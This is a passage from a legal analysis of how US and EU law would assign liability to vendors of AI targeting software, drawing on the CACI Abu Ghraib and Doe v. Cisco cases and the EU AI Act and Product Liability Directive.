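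Contractors' lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. Robert Wagman told Bloomberg Law that it "does not change anything" and that contractors can still invoke immunity when the government is at fault. Alex Sarria called the new standard unworkable because the military asks companies to support nearly everything it does without always explaining how. His objection has some force for a mechanic at a remote base, who cannot ask for written orders before every repair, but much less for the vendor of a targeting tool, who can ask the army in peacetime to choose the threshold and approve each version.

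Freshfields' *Supreme Court Narrows "Battlefield Preemption" for Government Contractors* (2026) advises companies to negotiate clearer specifications and to record how they received and carried out the government's directions. If the army writes the conditions of its legal review into the contract, those conditions become government directions too. A vendor that retrained the example tool without the required tests would be in much the same position as Fluor when it ignored the escort rules. If the army lifted the conditions, the vendor would probably be protected.

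## Claims under international law and European product law

Some foreign victims have sued American contractors under international law instead of state tort law. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS) of 1789, which lets federal courts hear civil suits by foreigners for torts that violate international law or a US treaty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled out almost all modern claims under the ATS. In Europe, product liability rules that apply from December 9, 2026 may allow new claims against companies that sell targeting software there.

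The Alien Tort Statute (ATS) gives courts power to hear a case but does not itself create a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court let judges recognize a new claim if the rule of international law behind it was as clear and widely accepted as those known in 1789, such as the ban on piracy. Judges also had to consider whether the claim would interfere with foreign policy.

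### The verdict against CACI and its reversal

Four former Abu Ghraib detainees sued CACI in 2008, and three of them reached trial. The plaintiffs alleged that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning, not that the interrogators had beaten them. The Fourth Circuit found that the contract documents placed the interrogators under military command, but that in practice the military supervised them poorly and CACI staff directed military police.

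The first jury, in April 2024, could not agree. In November a second jury awarded each of the three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. Fortune (2024) reported that CACI blamed the abuse on a group of reckless military police.

In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026) explains why each of CACI's defenses failed. The last column of the table covers the same defenses for the example tool's vendor.

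| CACI's defense | The court's answer | Position of the example tool's vendor |
|---|---|---|
| It shared the government's immunity | CACI never argued that the government had authorized the specific acts | Stronger, if the army ordered the threshold |
| The case raised a political question | Judges may be unable to review whether military conduct was reasonable, but they can review whether it was lawful | Stronger, because a mistaken strike usually raises a question of reasonableness |
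| Federal law displaced the claims | That rule concerned state law, and these claims arose under federal law | *Hencely* now governs claims under state law |
| State secrets prevented a fair defense | The trial revealed no secrets, and CACI could still contest the abuse and its own role | Uncertain, because the error rates may be secret |
| The army was the interrogators' real employer | The evidence showed that CACI had the power to control them | Little use to a company that supplies software |

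The detainees' victory lasted less than six months. After the Supreme Court's June ruling in the *Cisco* case, they argued that their claims corresponded to piracy, which judges could still recognize. They said that CACI, like pirates, had pursued profit through cruelty, without any government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, but it ordered the case dismissed on August 28. Judge Quattlebaum wrote in a concurrence that piracy means robbery at sea and that the plaintiffs had never pleaded it.

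The Fourth Circuit also vacated its March opinion, so its rulings on CACI's defenses no longer bind any court. The plaintiffs had dropped their state-law claims years earlier. *Hencely* would have made those claims easier to sustain, but it is probably too late to bring them again more than twenty years after the abuse.

### Surveillance software built for China

*Doe v. Cisco* is closer to decision support, because the defendant supplied software that identified people and a government then decided what to do to them. Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American sued the network equipment company Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. Twelve sued over their own treatment, and two sued on behalf of a relative who had died or disappeared. The Chinese authorities had persecuted the plaintiffs or their relatives for practicing Falun Gong, a religion that the Communist Party set out to suppress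 in 1999.

The plaintiffs' allegations have not been proved. The courts assumed they were true to decide whether the suit could proceed. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), the complaint describes a surveillance system called the Golden Shield, which Chinese police chose Cisco to help design in 2001. Cisco's engineers in California allegedly analyzed how Falun Gong believers behaved online and built a library of patterns, called "signatures", that identified individual believers. The system allegedly linked the results to databases of the believers' families, contacts and past interrogations. Cisco allegedly added new signatures in regular updates and trained the officers who used them. Several plaintiffs say that interrogators used the stored information to threaten their relatives during torture.

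The most important allegation for software vendors is the customization. An ordinary router carries any kind of traffic, but a library of signatures for one religion has little use except to find its members. The plaintiffs also allege that Cisco's brochures offered its services for the campaign against Falun Gong. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that supported Cisco, stresses that the company sold its products lawfully under US Commerce Department rules.

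The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a wrong. Under international law, the help must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must have a guilty state of mind. The Ninth Circuit held that the alleged help was substantial because the police could not have identified the plaintiffs without it and China could not yet build such a system itself.

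Cisco replied that police could also use its tools lawfully. In response, the court cited the Zyklon B case, in which a British tribunal convicted suppliers after the Second World War for selling a legal pesticide that they knew the SS would use to kill people. The test is therefore the actual effect of the help, and supplying a product with lawful uses can still count as assistance.

American courts disagreed about the state of mind that makes a helper liable. The Second and Fourth Circuits required the helper to act with the purpose of advancing the crime, following the wording of the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Ninth Circuit favored a knowledge test, which most war crimes tribunals have used. A company that knows its customer will torture people but cares only about the sale would be liable under the knowledge test, though perhaps not under the purpose test.

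Both tests suit deliberate crimes better than errors. The example tool's vendor gives the army substantial help if strikes depend on the tool's flags. But a mistaken strike caused by a wrong flag is not usually a war crime, so a vendor that knows the tool's error rate does not necessarily know that it is assisting one. If the vendor keeps sending updates after learning that the army attacks every flagged vehicle on the quiet road without checking, although more than half are civilian, that would probably show knowledge but not purpose. Purpose would be easier to prove if the vendor had trained the tool to recognize vehicles belonging to a religious minority.

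### What the Supreme Court left open

None of this can now support a suit under the Alien Tort Statute (ATS). In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on June 23, 2026, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law. She reasoned that such suits always risk interfering with foreign policy and that creating rights to sue is a job for Congress. Without a claim for the underlying violation, there could be none for aiding and abetting it. The Court did not disturb claims for the three offenses lawyers associate with the statute's passage in 1789: piracy, violations of safe conduct and attacks on the rights of ambassadors.

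The American plaintiff had also sued Cisco's executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Eight justices agreed that that wording does not cover a person who merely helps the torturer.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why judges may recognize three old claims but never a fourth. Barrett answered that the Court had only ever specifically mentioned those three, and that people might have relied on them. That explains why the Court stopped there, but it does not fully answer her objection. On foreign policy, Sotomayor pointed out that Congress and the executive had both condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and that China had filed nothing opposing the suit. Her foreign policy argument is persuasive for this case but less so for a suit over a US ally's air strikes, where a judgment could easily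 embarrass the government.

The Court decided who may create a right to sue and did not rule on whether the alleged conduct was lawful. Cisco did not dispute in the Supreme Court that international law recognizes liability for aiding and abetting. An executive who helps with war crimes can still face prosecution in a court that has jurisdiction. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, and it requires that someone accused of aiding a crime acted for the purpose of facilitating it.

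For a vendor of targeting software, the two cases remove the claim that best fitted deliberate abuse by its customer. The Court noted that ATS plaintiffs had rarely won a final judgment but had often obtained large settlements, so the cases also remove some pressure to settle. A family harmed by an error loses less, because it would seldom have had an ATS claim anyway. It can still sue under ordinary tort law, within the limits that *Hencely* set.

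State law may also cover deliberate abuse. The Cisco plaintiffs had claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment, and in September 2026 they argued that the ATS still lets a federal court hear them. Cisco replied that they had raised the argument too late and that the Constitution does not allow federal jurisdiction over the claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, calls it "beyond obvious" that the statute covers such claims. The statute's text favors this reading because it refers to torts without naming their source. A single foreign family suing an American vendor seldom needs this argument, because federal courts can already hear most large disputes between foreigners and American companies.

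A vendor that sells directly to a foreign army may have weaker defenses. *Boyle* covers decisions of the US government, so a threshold chosen by another country's army would probably not qualify. But American judges often refuse to question what a foreign government did on its own territory, which could still end the suit.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

European law has separate rules for checking AI before sale and for compensating people it harms. The checks are in the AI Act, a European Union regulation of 2024. Providers of "high-risk" systems must manage risks, examine their training data and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also design the system so that it can keep logs automatically and its users can guard against automation bias. They must assess whether it meets the rules before they sell it.

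This is nearly everything a reviewer would want to know about the example tool. But Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies, so a vendor that sells the tool only to armed forces has none of these duties.

The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. This reasoning depends on someone applying international law to the software before it is used. The Dutch definition of what needs an Article 36 review probably leaves out the example tool, so the Dutch army could buy it without that review or the Act's checks.

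The EU AI Act excludes AI systems only if they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the vendor also sells the tool to border police, the Act applies to it, though the strictest duties depend on whether that use is on the Act's high-risk list. If it is, the vendor would have to produce accuracy figures and technical documents that an army's reviewer could ask to see. An army that prefers products with a civilian market may therefore get better evidence than one that orders a purely military tool.

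### Who can claim under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products placed on the EU market after December 8, 2026, and the old law still governs earlier ones. Member states have to write the new rules into national law, and a family would rely on that national law in court.

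The directive's definition of a product includes software, whereas American courts are still divided on whether software is a product. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists stand-alone programs, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Calling the example tool a service would therefore not help its vendor.

Any natural person who suffers damage can claim, and so can the heirs of someone who died. The text does not require the claimant to be a consumer, a buyer or a European. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for work. If an aircraft destroyed a truck used only for farm work and killed its driver, the driver's family could claim for the death but not for the truck.

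Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires.

Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no military exclusion. Lawmakers adopted both laws in the same year and could have included one in the directive, so the better reading is that it covers military software. A vendor could still argue that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and that lawmakers passed the directive to regulate the ordinary market. No court has decided the question.

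The place of sale also matters, because the directive covers products supplied for use on the Union market. If a German vendor sold the example tool to the US Army, the directive probably would not cover it. If the vendor sold the tool to the German army, which then used it only abroad, the vendor could argue that the tool was never for use in the Union. The family would answer that a German buyer acquired it in Germany. Under the EU's rules on which country's law applies to product claims, the place of purchase can point to German law even when the injury happened elsewhere, but those rules were not written with military suppliers in mind.

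### The example tool sold by a European vendor

The table covers the four claims discussed under *Hencely*, assuming that the directive applies and that the German army uses the tool on the quiet road.

| What the family blames | Likely result under the directive | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| An undisclosed faulty update | The vendor is probably liable, because it controlled the update | Whether updates can bring a tool sold before December 9, 2026 under the new rules |
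| A false alarm rate hidden from the army | The vendor is probably liable, because judges consider how it presented the product | How far a bystander can rely on what the vendor told the army |
| A threshold set by the army | Uncertain, though the vendor loses its best American defense | Whether an army's instructions can excuse the vendor |
| The commander's decision to strike | The vendor is not liable unless the tool was also defective | Whether hurried approval counts as foreseeable use |

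The main legal question about the threshold is whether the tool is defective. The vendor can argue that every detector makes mistakes and that the army knew the error rate. The family can point to the directive's instruction to consider reasonably foreseeable use, which arguably includes hurried approval. If a product's "very purpose" is to prevent damage, the directive also counts any failure to prevent it against the product. The vendor would say its tool exists to find military vehicles, while the family would say that telling them apart from civilian ones is the same task.

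If the tool is defective, the vendor escapes liability by proving that the defect is due to "compliance of the product with legal requirements". This defence resembles *Boyle* but is probably much narrower. The 1985 law referred to mandatory regulations issued by public authorities, and a threshold in a purchase contract is a term the vendor agreed to, not a regulation. A binding ministry rule that all such tools must use the loose threshold would come closer to qualifying. A rule requiring only 90% detection would not be enough if the vendor could have met it with fewer false alarms by using better training data, because the rule would not then have caused the defect.

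A vendor might do better with the defense for component makers, who are not liable if the defect comes from the main manufacturer's design or instructions. Anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer. If the army built its own targeting system and ordered the tool as a component, the vendor could argue that the army was the manufacturer and chose the threshold. It is hard to predict whether a judge would accept this argument, because lawmakers wrote the rule with ordinary supply chains in mind.

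The directive is stricter than *Boyle*, which excuses a supplier for weaknesses it never looked for. To be excused for an undiscovered defect under the directive, the vendor must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover it. The example tool's vendor would not be excused for failing to test on farm trucks, because that test would have revealed the weakness.

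A third party's act, such as the commander's decision, does not reduce the vendor's liability if a defect in the product was also a cause. A vendor that would owe only its own share in some American states could therefore owe the whole amount in Europe. Neither a contract nor national law may limit what the injured person can recover. An army could still promise to repay the vendor, since that would not affect the family's claim.

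Proving a claim is easier than in the United States, at least in principle. Once a family makes its claim plausible, the judge can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The two-in-three chance that the faulty update caused the flag could then be enough, unless the vendor rebutted it.

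Military secrecy could undo much of this. The disclosure duty covers only evidence the vendor has, and the army usually holds the strike log. Judges must also protect confidential information, and no court has decided whether a vendor "fails to disclose" error rates that the state has classified. Breaching mandatory safety rules normally creates a presumption of defect, but the AI Act excludes purely military tools, so the family could not rely on a breach of its rules to raise that presumption.

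The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims over AI. It would have let judges order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The disclosure rule would probably not have covered the example tool, because the proposal borrowed the AI Act's definition of high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a family that wants to argue that the vendor was careless has to use national negligence law, which the Product Liability Directive leaves in place.
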